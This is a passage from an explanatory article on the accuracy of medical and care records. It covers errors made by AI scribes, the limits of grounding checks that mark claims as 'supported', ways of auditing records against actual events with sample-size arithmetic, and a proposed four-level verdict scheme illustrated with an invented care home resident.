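Stanciuc describes a patient in England who was told they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", but a scribe had dropped the first word. The following steps show what could happen after that error.

1. The scribe's draft says that the patient has demyelination.
2. The clinician skims the draft, finds it fluent and plausible, and signs it.
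3. The note enters the record, and software attaches a diagnosis code to it.
4. The clinic deletes the recording.
5. A year later, another doctor asks an AI for a summary. The AI retrieves the signed note and writes "history of demyelination".
6. The grounding check finds the same statement in the note and returns "supported".

By the last step, an AI's mistake has become the evidence for another AI's claim, and the check treats it like any other signed entry. Here the original test result still exists, so a check that retrieved it might detect the contradiction. Another error that Stanciuc reports would be harder to catch. A scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. No document would show that this conversation didn't happen, so the only clue would be that Prozac is missing from the prescription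 list.

How often such errors enter the record depends on how well clinicians review the drafts:

serious inventions in the record = number of notes × serious inventions per draft × share that reviewers miss

Suppose a patient's record has 30 notes drafted by an AI scribe, and clinicians miss one serious invention in five. At the average rate Asgari and colleagues found, the record would contain 30 × 84/450 × 0.2, or about 1.1 serious inventions. With their revised template, it would contain 30 × 1/25 × 0.2, or 0.24. The miss rate of one in five is an assumption, and a clinician who spends two minutes on a long draft could miss many more.

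The error can also spread through the scribe. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* explains that some scribes use information from existing health records as well as the conversation. Such a scribe could copy last year's false diagnosis into today's draft, even if nobody mentioned it during the visit. The copy would look like confirmation, and copy-detection software would probably miss it if the model had reworded the sentence.

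It would help readers to know which notes a scribe had drafted. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* calls it good practice to say so in the text. At the CELCIS webinar, by contrast, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said managers there check that records are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI wrote them. A child's file should be personal, but readers who can't tell that a scribe drafted a note won't know to look for the errors scribes typically make.

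### After the recording is gone

NHS England's guidance says that once a professional has signed off the summary, the clinic could delete the recording and transcript and keep only the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the scribe's safety and accuracy. The suggested wording for telling patients about the scribe says the clinic will delete the recording after checking the notes.

Deleting the recordings spares clinics from having to protect thousands of intimate conversations, and patients may speak more freely if they know the recording will soon be gone. But deletion also removes the main advantage that AI scribes had over typed notes, a recording to check the notes against. If somebody later disputes an entry, nobody can find out whether the scribe made a transcription error, the doctor misspoke or the patient misremembers the conversation.

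This particularly affects people whose speech the software interprets poorly. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes a patient with a communication disability who read the AI's notes and found they weren't "my recollection of events or what I intended to say". Without the recording, the patient has only their own account to dispute the signed note.

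Even a short delay before deletion is useful if the reviewer uses it. Menz and colleagues' scribe kept pictures of the packages and a transcript, which a reviewer could use to resolve all ten omissions in the video test. A transcript alone is a weaker safeguard, because AI produced that too. If the software mishears a drug name, the same wrong name will appear in the transcript and the note. A grounding check that compares them will return "supported", so somebody has to listen to the recording to find the error.

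Even an accurate recording shows only what people said, which may be wrong. NHS England gives the example of a professional who says during a recorded conversation that a patient has a diagnosis the patient doesn't have.

### Choosing what the scribe writes

Morgan calls his council's scribe, "somewhat clumsily", a Dictaphone and a typist. That is fair if the tool only transcribes. Three scholars quoted by Durham University offer a more accurate comparison for a tool that summarises. They liken it to another clinician in the room, who makes judgements, selects what to include and brings in assumptions.

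Some of those selections come from the template, which somebody chose for a purpose. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, the earlier template had a heading for reassurance and the patient's understanding of their care. The revised template dropped that heading and told the model always to document whether the patient had drug allergies, which makes sense for a prescriber. The researchers counted fewer errors in the revised notes, but a reader who wants to know whether the patient understood the plan might find less in them.

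The same thing could happen to the social worker who assessed a woman of 84 for a funding panel. Suppose the council sets up its scribe to organise notes under the panel's criteria. The recording would include the woman's claim that she managed perfectly well and her quarrel with her daughter, but the draft might reduce all this to "unable to prepare meals". The worker would no longer have to write from memory two days later, but the assessment would still be written for the panel.

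People also speak differently when they know software is listening. In a poll of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch England, 48% said they would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 28% when discussing mental health and 23% domestic abuse. One patient who learned afterwards that a doctor had used a scribe said they would have held some things back had they known. In the Ada study, social workers described children who were uneasy about the device because of bad experiences in recorded police interviews. The poll measured comfort, not what people withhold. Still, an AI summary that mentions no violence at home deserves less trust if the person knew software was recording them.

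A scribe has little to record when care involves little talking. A recording of the nurse's 25 minutes with Mrs Jones, for example, might contain a few kind words and the sound of a tap. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the scribe often failed to summarise the physical examination properly because the doctor had not described the findings aloud in enough detail. The scribe's notes were generally longer than the doctors' own but recorded fewer symptom variables, even after the doctors had added findings by hand.

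One remedy is to train staff to say more aloud. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* recommends clear verbalisation, and NHS England suggests that clinics may need to teach staff which speech patterns and words to use. This should make notes more complete, but it makes the recording less useful as a check on them. If a doctor says "ears normal" because the scribe needs to hear it, the recording proves that she said it, but not that she examined the ears. The old template had the same weakness, but a patient who hears a doctor describe an examination that never took place can object.

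### Billing, and writing for software

In the United States, the fee for most visits depends on the complexity of the decisions or the time spent, so AI scribes could affect payment without inventing anything. For example, a patient with a cough might mention her diabetes and an old knee injury. A tired physician would leave both out of the note, but the scribe includes them, which makes the visit look more complex.

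If a hospital's billing levels rise after it introduces a scribe, there are at least two possible explanations. Physicians may have been doing complex work all along without documenting it, in which case the new bills are more accurate. Or the scribe may be listing conditions that had no effect on the visit. The notes can't show which explanation is right, because a fuller note would justify the higher bill either way. Better evidence would come from comparing the same physicians before and after the scribe was introduced, and checking whether prescriptions, tests, referrals and visit length changed along with the billing level.

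Total income is a poor substitute for that comparison. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* reports that physicians who used scribes had about half an extra visit a week, which would raise income even if visits were billed at the same level as before. The invented billing details that physicians reported to Dai and colleagues are a reason to check individual bills, but they don't show whether scribes raise billing levels overall.

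Insurers and Medicare's auditors are also turning to AI, so an AI scribe may soon draft a note that another program reads before any human does. Something similar has begun in British child protection. The Disclosure and Barring Service decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, reports that the service now attaches an AI summary to every referral it receives, about 1,200 a month. There is no published figure for the summaries' accuracy.

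Writing for a program can make notes clearer. The physician on the Dutch cancer ward who wrote "Origin?" might instead write that he didn't know where the infection was, which would help a new colleague as much as the software. But when a program rewards particular wording, people have a reason to use it whether or not it is true. Suppose an insurer's software approves a higher fee when the note says "scan images reviewed". At first, physicians write this in 90% of the visits in which they looked at the scan and in 10% of those in which they didn't, so the phrase multiplies the odds that they looked by nine. After the insurer rejects some bills, the hospital adds the phrase to its scribe's template. It then appears in 98% of the visits in which physicians looked and 95% of those in which they didn't, and multiplies the odds by only about 1.03 (0.98/0.95). A grounding check would return "supported"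 for the phrase in both periods.

Grounding checks can create the same incentive. If a nursing home's managers track how many of the AI's claims the record supports, the quickest way to improve the figure may be to have the scribe write entries in the words the AI tends to use. The figure would rise even if nobody knew more about the residents. Whoever runs the check should ask for the scribe's current template and its earlier versions, and find out who requested each change.

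## Measure how far the record departs from events

A template's history can suggest which entries are likely to be false, but not how many are. Finding out how many requires comparing a sample of entries with an independent source (evidence about the event that doesn't come from the entry itself). This takes much more work than running a grounding check.

### What to count

Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, sent actors posing as patients to primary care practices in New Jersey, where the actors secretly recorded their visits. For each task the clinician should have done, such as asking about depression, the researchers checked whether they could hear it on the recording and whether it was in the clinician's note. There are four possible results, shown here with invented numbers for 100 tasks.

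| | Happened | Did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| In the note | 45 | 15 |
| Not in the note | 10 | 30 |

A checker can get three figures from this table:

record reliability = 45 / (45 + 15) = 75%

share of events that staff recorded = 45 / (45 + 10) = 82%

share of unrecorded tasks that happened = 10 / (10 + 30) = 25%

Schwartz and colleagues call tasks that were in the note but not on the recording "fictitious". These made up 18% of all tasks before the clinicians received feedback on their notes and 16% afterwards. The total includes tasks that clinicians left out of the note. In the invented table, fictitious tasks make up 15% of all tasks but 25% of the entries. Readers of a published error rate should therefore check what the researchers divided by.

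### Ways to find out what happened

No single source works for every kind of entry.

| Source | Main cost | Ethical difficulty | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer in the room | Training and many hours of watching | Patients lose privacy, and researchers may mislead staff | Quick or technical actions, and whatever happens after the observer leaves |
| Audio recording | Hours of listening | Someone must protect intimate conversations | Silent examinations and physical care |
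| Video recording | Several cameras and hours of viewing | It may show people undressed | Anything outside the picture |
| Unannounced actors | Fees, scripts and training | They deceive staff and take up appointments | Illnesses that nobody can act, and care over weeks |
| Examining the person | A trained examiner | The person has to undergo another examination | Care that leaves no trace, and problems that have healed |
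| Data from another body | Access and matching | It reuses personal data | Events the other body never saw |
| Sensors | Equipment and upkeep | People live under constant surveillance | Who acted, and how well |
| Asking the person | Very little | Finding an error can be upsetting | Whatever the person can't see, understand or remember |

*Study design and ethical considerations related to using direct observation* (Berdahl and Schriger, 2020) explains why the emergency department study used undergraduate observers. Audio recordings would have missed most of the physical examination. Video would have needed at least two camera angles, and patients with embarrassing conditions might have refused to be filmed. The American College of Emergency Physicians opposes the use of fictitious patients because they may delay care for critically ill people. Physician observers would have been expensive,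 and colleagues might have behaved differently in front of them. Undergraduates were cheaper and attracted little attention in a teaching hospital, where students often follow doctors around.

The researchers also had to hide the study's purpose from the physicians for almost two years. Several asked what the researchers were "really studying". When they learned the answer, some felt betrayed and others feared legal trouble, although a federal certificate protected the researchers from having to disclose the data in a legal case. Three of the 12 physicians withdrew. In the Australian ward round study, by contrast, Treloar and colleagues put a camera in plain view, and none of the 28 doctors refused or withdrew.

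Deceiving staff may be justified for a single study that could change national policy, as Berdahl and Schriger hoped theirs would. It is a poor basis for routine monitoring, because a hospital can't fool the same staff every year and needs their cooperation afterwards.

In long-term care, the best source is often something other than direct observation. The Norwegian researchers who examined residents' skin could find pressure ulcers, and the American investigators who searched hospital claims could find serious falls that nursing homes had not reported. Neither method could show whether somebody turned a resident at two in the morning. A pressure sensor in the mattress could show that the resident's weight shifted then, but not whether an assistant turned him or he moved himself, or whether anyone looked at his skin. A nursing home could combine the sensor data with a few unannounced night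 visits.

### Actors who pose as patients

An actor can record a visit without the physician knowing which patient to be careful with. Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, used this method with 36 physicians in the health system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Eight trained actors played four different cases, and the researchers compared the notes from 105 visits with hidden audio recordings. (A different team, Michael Weiner and colleagues, filmed the 49 visits with real veterans.)

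The researchers found 636 errors. Physicians left out 455 findings from the visits, and the notes included 181 findings that did not occur. On average, a note had about four omissions and nearly two false findings, and 90% of notes had at least one error. These counts are not enough to calculate how reliable the record is, because that also depends on how many recorded findings were correct.

The errors also affected billing levels. In 21 visits the note justified a higher level than the recording did, and in four a lower one. The notes supported billing 40 visits at level 4, one of the higher levels, while the recordings supported only 23. Careless mistakes should have raised and lowered the level about equally often, so the imbalance suggests that the payment rules influenced what physicians wrote. However, the recordings were audio only, so a physician who examined an actor without speaking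 could appear to have invented the findings. Weiner and colleagues warn against generalising their error rates to other physicians, since the sample was small and came from one health system.

Researchers can tell clinicians in advance that actors will visit them posing as patients. Schwartz and colleagues told clinicians that four actors would visit over 18 months, and 59 of 64 agreed to take part. One staff member in each practice helped schedule the visits and kept the false patients out of the billing data. After each visit, the researchers emailed the clinician to ask whether the patient had been real. Clinicians suspected an actor in 19 visits and believed the patient was real in 73, but did not answer for the other 125, so the overall rate of suspicion is unknown. Two extra visits to a clinician, with feedback and coaching, cost about $700 before overheads.

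An actor normally arrives as a new patient with no earlier notes, so the visit can't show how often physicians carry forward outdated text, a problem that matters for grounding checks. Real patients' visits can. UIC's *Patients go undercover to record encounters with doctors* describes a study in which 774 patients secretly recorded their visits with 139 doctors. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were recording. The study examined whether doctors took patients' circumstances into account, but researchers could use the same method to check notes.

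### Errors that patients find

The easiest way to check notes against events is to ask the person they are about. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed patients at three American health systems that let them read their notes online. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious.

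At two of the health systems, the survey asked respondents to describe the mistake. Of the 356 usable descriptions of "very serious" mistakes, 27.5% concerned a diagnosis, 23.9% the medical history and 14.0% medicines or allergies. Another 6.7% concerned the physical examination, including examinations that patients said had not taken place. One note recorded "DCIS", an early form of breast cancer that has not spread, as "disseminated cancer", and another physician sent the patient condolences.

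Patients also report many errors in newer surveys. In March 2025, 23% of 1,800 adults in England said they had noticed inaccurate or missing information in their medical records (Healthwatch, *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records*, 2025). Of those, 16% said the record had the wrong medication, 9% that it listed a condition they did not have, and 29% that it left out a condition they did have. Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere, since the NHS app usually shows patients only a summary of their family doctor's record, often going back no further than November 2023. In a Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, 51% of people who had received mental health care reported an error.

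These percentages measure how many people noticed a mistake, not what share of the statements in a record are correct. Someone who reads 500 correct statements and one false one counts the same as someone whose whole history belongs to another patient. Bell and colleagues found that 27% of people who had read four or more notes reported a mistake, compared with 10% of those who had read one. The notes may have been no worse, since people who read more have more chances to find an error.

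The surveys found opposite age patterns in who reports errors. In Bell and colleagues' US survey, 11% of people aged 18 to 24 reported a mistake, compared with 23% of those aged 65 or over. In England, 33% of the youngest group had noticed one, compared with 17% of people over 65. The reversal probably reflects, at least in part, who reads their notes and who answers surveys, rather than how accurate the records are in each country. Only 21.7% of the people Bell and colleagues invited responded, and nobody checked the reported mistakes against other evidence.

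People who volunteer corrections are an even more selective group. From 2015 to 2021, patients in the Swedish region of Uppsala could attach comments to their notes and let staff see them. Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026), in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, found that 590 of 1,655 comments concerned perceived inaccuracies, such as a note about the wrong foot. But only 659 people in a region of about 400,000 had left comments, and patients had to switch the function on again at every login. A hospital that received few such comments could not conclude that its notes were accurate. *Prevalence and types of errors in the electronic health record* is the plan for a systematic review of studies of errors that patients and staff have found.

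Patients would be more useful as a source if the hospital asked them about particular entries rather than whether they had ever found a mistake. It could pick ten statements from yesterday's note and ask about each one, for example "Did the doctor look in your ears?" The hospital would then know how many of the ten the patient confirmed.

Patients can also be wrong. In *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009), Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues reviewed studies that compared patients' reports with direct observation. In two of the studies, patients who said a doctor had not given certain advice or had not measured their blood pressure were right more than 90% of the time. When they said the doctor had advised them about smoking, they were right only about half the time. Part of the difference arises because doctors seldom gave such advice, so patients who said "no" were likely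 to be right. A patient's denial that an examination took place is a good reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the examination didn't happen.

### What a "supported" verdict is worth

Once we have an estimate of record reliability, we can calculate how likely a supported claim is to be true. When a check returns "supported", either the record contains the claim or the check has made a mistake. The claim could be true in both cases, so

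P(true | supported) = P(recorded | supported) × P(true | recorded) + P(not recorded | supported) × P(true | not recorded)

where P(true | supported) means the probability that a claim is true, given that the check has marked it as supported.

The formula assumes that once we know whether the record contains a claim, the verdict gives us no further information about whether the claim is true. A judge model that used medical knowledge to reject implausible entries would break this assumption, and the claims it marked as supported might be true more often than the formula predicts. The assumption is reasonable if the judge follows its instructions and approves nearly everything the record contains.

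The emergency department study provides figures for a worked example. Berdahl and colleagues confirmed 760 of 1,429 documented examinations of a body system, or 53.2%. Let's assume that 95% of the check's "supported" verdicts are right about the record, and that 10% of unrecorded claims are true. Then

P(true | supported) = 0.95 × 0.532 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.51

A supported claim about the examination is therefore about as likely to be false as true. A perfect check would raise the probability that the claim is true by only two percentage points, to 0.53. Raising the record's reliability by ten points, without changing the check, would add 9.5 points.

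The overall figure does not show the large differences between kinds of claim. The next table gives the same calculation for patients who came in with abdominal or genitourinary symptoms.

| Documented examination | Confirmed by observers | Value of the verdict, check right 95% of the time | Value of the verdict, perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All body systems, all patients | 760 of 1,429 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
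| Abdominal or genitourinary, these patients | 52 of 55 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Ears, nose and throat, these patients | 6 of 33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

One "supported" claim is very probably true and the other is very probably false, so an average would mislead the user about both. The average would also depend on which claims the AI happens to make. If nine out of ten claims in its summaries concerned the abdomen and one concerned the ears, the average would be 0.83. If the AI wrote more about ears, the average would fall, even though neither the record nor the check had changed. Reliability therefore has to be estimated separately for each kind of claim.

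In the studies that Hrisos and colleagues reviewed, the chance that a recorded action had taken place also varied widely by kind of action, from 0.30 to 0.92, with a median of 0.86. With the same 95% check, the chance that an action judged "supported" had taken place would range from 0.29 to 0.88.

Changing the assumption that 10% of unrecorded claims are true has little effect on the result, because only 5% of supported claims are unrecorded. Hrisos and colleagues found that a median of 27% of unrecorded actions had taken place, and using that figure raises the overall value from 0.51 to 0.52. The highest figure in their review, 61%, raises it to 0.54.

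The 95% is the share of "supported" verdicts that are right, whereas a vendor's accuracy figure may cover all verdicts. Suppose a check is right about 95% of recorded claims and 95% of unrecorded ones. If the record contains half of the AI's claims, 95% of the "supported" verdicts will be right. If the record contains only a fifth of them, because the AI invents a lot, the share falls to 83%. The buyer should ask for this share, measured on the output of the AI that the organisation plans to use.

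An organisation that can observe events could also skip the formula and test directly how many supported claims are true. The formula, however, lets it reuse its estimate of record reliability when it changes the AI or the check.

### How many statements to check

The number of statements needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected reliability, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the usual value for 95% confidence. If nobody knows the reliability in advance, p = 0.5 is the safest choice because it gives the largest sample. For a margin of 5 percentage points,

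n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2

so the sample needs 385 statements.

This assumes that the statements are independent, but statements from one note tend to be right or wrong together. A physician in a hurry may leave a whole template unedited. To allow for this, multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of statements taken from each note and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten statements per note and a mild correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45 and the sample grows to 557 statements, or 560 from 56 notes.

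Taking ten statements from each note is usually cheaper than taking one, even though the total sample is larger. Observation is the expensive part, and taking ten means observing 56 visits instead of 385. At the price Schwartz and colleagues give, 56 actor visits would cost a little under $20,000 before overheads.

The correlation between ticks from one night can be much higher than 0.05. In the night log, for example, a care assistant entered all five turns at 06:40. At a correlation of 0.05, the home would need data from 93 nights. A correlation of 0.5 seems more realistic when one person fills in the whole row from memory, and the home would then need 231 nights. A pilot of 20 or 30 nights would give a rough estimate of the correlation before anyone decided how many nights to include.

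Statements by the same writer can be correlated too. The nine physicians in the emergency department study contributed an average of 159 examination statements each. If the correlation within each physician's statements were 0.05, the 1,429 statements would give only as much precision as about 160 independent ones, and the margin of error would be nearly 8 points instead of under 3. For the same number of notes, it is therefore better to sample more writers, especially where writers differ as much as the interns on the Australian wards.

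The sample size applies to each kind of claim separately, so precise estimates for five kinds would require nearly 2,000 statements, even if the statements were uncorrelated. Few organisations can check that many, but they can start with about 50 of each kind. That gives a margin of about 14 percentage points, which is enough to tell a very reliable kind from a very unreliable one. In the emergency department study, 55 abdominal examinations and 33 ear, nose and throat examinations were enough to show such a difference. If we ignore correlations, the 95% range is 85% to 98% for the abdominal examinations and 9% to 34% for the ear, nose and throat examinations. The organisation can then collect more statements for the kinds in between, or for those where a mistake could cause serious harm.

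### When the comparison itself is wrong

An observer who misses an examination makes a true entry look false. If the source never reports an event that did not happen, then

share of entries confirmed = record reliability × share of true entries that the source detects

Hrisos and colleagues describe a study in which video captured a median of 48% of what happened in a consultation, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the action. If staff recorded an action with 90% reliability and the camera caught 48% of such actions, the researchers could confirm from the video that staff had recorded only 43% of them. They might then attribute the shortfall to poor recording by staff when the cause was a badly placed camera.

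Observers can agree with each other and still miss part of an examination. In the emergency department study, two observers watched the same examination in 53 visits and agreed on 96.8% of what they recorded. But they had received the same training and may both have missed the same quick glance at a patient's throat. A better test is to have a physician perform a known list of examinations, some of them quickly, and count how many the observers notice. If they notice 90%, the 53.2% in the study would correspond to a true reliability of about 59%.

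Observation can also change what it measures, because staff tend to take more care when they know someone is watching. An observer on a nursing home's night shift may see every resident turned on time, even if this is not usual. Concealing which visits count reduces the problem, as does using data that existed before anyone planned the study, such as hospital claims. If observers have to be present, the organisation can compare notes from the observed shifts with those from the weeks before. A sudden drop in the number of normal findings would suggest that staff had changed how they write their notes.

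Requiring consent creates another bias. Berdahl and colleagues left out the most severely ill patients, and Treloar and colleagues included only patients who understood English well and could consent. These exclusions protect people, but they leave out many who can't correct a false entry, such as nursing home residents with dementia. Their records may be less reliable than the ones researchers measured.

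Even a sound estimate becomes outdated. The emergency department figures predate Medicare's change to its payment rules. The studies that Hrisos and colleagues reviewed were published even earlier, from 1975 to 2004, before most clinics had software that could fill in an examination with one click. That may be one reason their median reliability was higher (0.86, compared with 0.53 in the emergency department), although they also looked at a different selection of actions.

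A hospital can use published figures to decide which entries to test first, but it shouldn't put them into the formula as if they described its own notes. It also needs a new sample after any change that affects how staff write, such as a new template, payment rule or AI scribe. If money is short, it can first recheck the kinds of entry the change was meant to affect.

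## Change what the check reports

An organisation that has sampled its records knows which kinds of entry to trust, but a nurse reading an AI summary still sees only the word "supported" beside each claim that matches a note. The check could report more, drawing on the rules that courts, clinical trials and data protection regulators use for when people may rely on a written record.

### When a court accepts a record

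American courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the trial that one side offers as proof of what it asserts. Rule 803(6) in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for business records. A court can admit a record of an event, opinion or diagnosis if it comes from someone with knowledge and dates from about the time of the event. The organisation must have kept the record as part of a regular activity and must make such records routinely. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that it is untrustworthy, as with missing entries.

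Making a record routinely isn't enough to make it admissible as a business record, the US Supreme Court held in 1943 in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (full text on Justia). Two days after a fatal accident at a railway crossing, the train's engineer gave a signed statement to a railroad official and a state representative. He died before the trial. The railroad offered the statement as a business record, saying it took such statements regularly. The Court rejected this argument because any company could then get its own version of an accident admitted by setting up a system for recording it. It distinguished accident reports, which are mainly useful in litigation, from payrolls and bills of lading, which help to run a railroad.

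The appeals court had relied more directly on motive. It said, according to vLex's *Hoffman v. Palmer*, that the writer must have had "no peculiarly powerful motive to misrepresent". One judge objected that this would exclude almost any grocer's account book. The committee that drafted the present rule discussed the dispute in its notes, which GovInfo publishes, and chose a compromise under which courts admit regular records by default but exclude them when the circumstances suggest they can't be trusted.

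The grocer example matters for care records because almost every entry in them could also protect the person who wrote it. A medication chart mainly helps the next nurse give the right dose. A manager's report after a resident's fall, written with a complaint already on its way, is closer to the engineer's statement. A log of when staff turned a resident in bed at night is somewhere in between. A possible motive of self-protection is a good reason to test an entry, but it doesn't justify discarding it.

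The committee also dealt with information from outsiders. When a police officer writes down what a bystander said, only the officer has a duty to be accurate, so most courts have refused to accept the report as proof of what the bystander described. Statements by the same speaker can also deserve different levels of trust. A patient's statement to a doctor that a car hit him is admissible, because he wants the right treatment. His statement that the car ran a red light ordinarily isn't, since the doctor doesn't need to know whose fault it was.

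When a court admits a record, it only agrees to consider it. The other side can still challenge it, and the judge or jury may not believe it. A "supported" result is about as strong as a decision to admit the record, but a busy reader can easily mistake it for the final judgment.

### Comparing forms with notes

Clinical trials have long used a check much like a grounding check. Hospital staff enter data about each participant into a form, and monitors then compare the form with the original notes. This is called source data verification or, in Applied Clinical Trials, source document verification. *Source data verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a review of the evidence, cites estimates that it takes 46% of monitors' time on site and accounts for 25% to 40% of the cost of trials.

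Source data verification, which checks trial data against the original records, corrects very little. Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,168 trials in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*. Verification led to corrections in only 1.1% of the data hospitals had entered, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality* (2014). *Impact of source data verification on data quality* found errors in 0.45% of more than 3 million entries rechecked from three large trials, which monitors had already verified in full or in part. Applied Clinical Trials' *Distinct RBM Divisions* reports that verification produced 7.8% of the questions trial staff raised about data, and that most of the rest came from people who reviewed the data centrally.

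These figures show that staff copied accurately, but not that the notes were right. Trials have a separate procedure for checking the notes, called source data review, in which monitors check the quality of the notes and whether staff followed the trial's plan. The 2014 analysis rated it more valuable than verification. TransCelerate, the industry group behind the analysis, had already developed a monitoring method that relies less on verification, so it had an interest in this result.

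These trials don't justify dropping grounding checks, because a language model may invent things that a clerk copying a number would not. But once an AI's error rate falls to 1% or 2%, checking its output against the notes again will probably find fewer errors than spending an afternoon checking the notes themselves.

### Opinions that are accurate and wrong

British data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. According to guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a record of an opinion can meet this requirement even if the opinion turns out to be wrong. Readers must be able to tell from the record that they are reading an opinion and, where it matters, who held it. When an opinion relied on incorrect information, the record should mention that too.

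Early diagnoses are the standard example. ICO's *Your right to get your data corrected* explains that when a doctor suspects one illness and later finds another, both should usually stay in the record because together they account for the patient's treatment. The record remains accurate as long as the later finding is clear.

An AI summary can easily leave out who made a judgement, when they made it and how sure they were. Suppose a note reads "Dr Shah thought this was probably Parkinson's disease", and a letter six months later rules it out. A summary that says "she has Parkinson's disease" presents Dr Shah's earlier, tentative opinion as a current fact. The same thing happens when a social worker's judgement that a mother "failed to engage" appears in a summary as a fact about the mother.

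The ICO expects an organisation that gets information from somebody else to record it correctly, record where it came from and take reasonable steps to check it. What counts as reasonable depends on how the information will be used. An employer hiring a driver should see proof that the applicant is allowed to drive the vehicle, but needn't check whether he worked as a department store Father Christmas twenty years ago. If a decision could seriously affect someone, the organisation may need independent confirmation of the information.

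### Four verdicts in place of one

The legal rules and the trial evidence suggest splitting "supported" into four verdicts.

| Verdict | When the check returns it |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | Another entry conflicts with the claim, or a later one corrects it |
| Recorded as opinion | The record contains only somebody's judgement or account of the matter |
| Documented once | The claim goes back to one entry, however many notes repeat it |
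| Documented by independent sources | At least two people or instruments recorded it without relying on each other |

The "Not addressed" verdict stays as it is. If the record supports only part of a claim, the software should split the claim and give each part its own verdict.

The check should apply the verdicts in the order of the table. It has to look for contradictions first, because two old entries that agree could otherwise hide a recent change. It should then separate judgements and reported speech from observations. It should count sources only after that, tracing copied text to its origin. Two forms don't count as independent sources if the same nurse filled in both from memory.

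Each verdict also needs to show its source in a line short enough to read at a glance, such as "night log, care assistant, entered 06:30", and to show if an AI scribe drafted the entry. *MedBeads* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a way of storing records for AI systems that would make this easier. Each item keeps its author and time, and nobody can overwrite it. A correction is a new item that points to the old one, so the software can give a model the current version and still show what it replaced. The software also lists any items it left out for lack of space. Nakajima built a working version with the records of 1,135 simulated patients, but hasn't shown that it makes AI answers more accurate. He also notes that the system can prove that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entry was true.

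The reader also needs to know how far to trust that kind of entry. An organisation can label each kind as high, medium or low, based on its own sample, and use "unknown" for kinds it hasn't tested. Most labels will be "unknown" at first.

Finally, some claims should go back to the person concerned or to a fresh observation. A simple rule is to check again when

(1 − r) × H > C

where r is the probability that the claim is true, H is the harm from acting on it if it is false, and C is the cost of checking. Say that asking a resident a question takes £2 of a nurse's time. If the claim is 50% likely to be true, asking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would do more than £4 of harm. At 95% the threshold is £40, and at 99% it is £200. A mistake that could put someone in hospital costs far more than any of these, so the nurse should ask even when the record is very reliable. The rule assumes that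 the answer settles the matter. If asking reveals only half of the errors, the thresholds double.

### Six claims about Mrs Alder

Mrs Alder is an invented 87-year-old care home resident. In May, a doctor who has never met her comes to treat her chest infection and reads an AI summary with six claims. The reliability levels in the table are also invented.

| Claim | What the record holds | Old verdict | New verdict | Next step |
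|---|---|---|---|---|
| She broke her left hip in March | The home's incident report and the hospital's X-ray report | Supported | Documented by independent sources, high reliability | None |
| She is allergic to penicillin | A doctor's letter from 2019, repeated in 14 later notes | Supported | Documented once, medium reliability | Avoid penicillin for now, and ask her and her daughter what happened |
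| She walks to meals with a frame | An assessment from January says so, but in April a physiotherapist wrote that she needed two people to help her stand | Supported | Contradicted by a later entry | Ask the staff who got her up this morning |
| Staff turned her every two hours last night | Five ticks, all entered at 06:30 | Supported | Documented once, low reliability | Look at her skin |
| She resists care | A care assistant's comment, after Mrs Alder twice pushed a flannel away | Supported | Recorded as opinion | Ask her whether washing hurts |
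| She swallows without difficulty | Nothing | Not addressed | Not addressed | Have someone trained check before her next meal |

The old check scores the summary five out of six, or 83%, and flags only the claim about swallowing. That claim matters because food or drink that goes down the wrong way can cause a chest infection. But the doctor would also have believed the claim that Mrs Alder could walk. The old check found an almost word-for-word match for it in the January assessment and searched no further. The assessment was probably right at the time, but she broke her hip two months later.

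The doctor can't decide what to do about the penicillin claim from the verdict alone. One letter from 2019 is fairly weak evidence, and if it is wrong, Mrs Alder is missing out on a useful group of antibiotics. But if it is right and the doctor ignores it, she could die. So today the doctor should treat the claim as true, and find out about the reaction when there is time.

Software could also build the verdicts into the wording of the summary, so that the doctor doesn't have to read any labels:

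"Mrs Alder broke her left hip in March. Her former doctor recorded a penicillin allergy in 2019 but did not describe the reaction. In January she walked to meals with a frame, but in April a physiotherapist wrote that she needed two people to help her stand. The night log shows five turns, all entered at 06:30. A care assistant described her as resisting care after she twice pushed a flannel away. Nobody has recorded how well she swallows."

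This takes 79 words instead of 34, but the doctor can see what each statement is based on.

### What models can do to help

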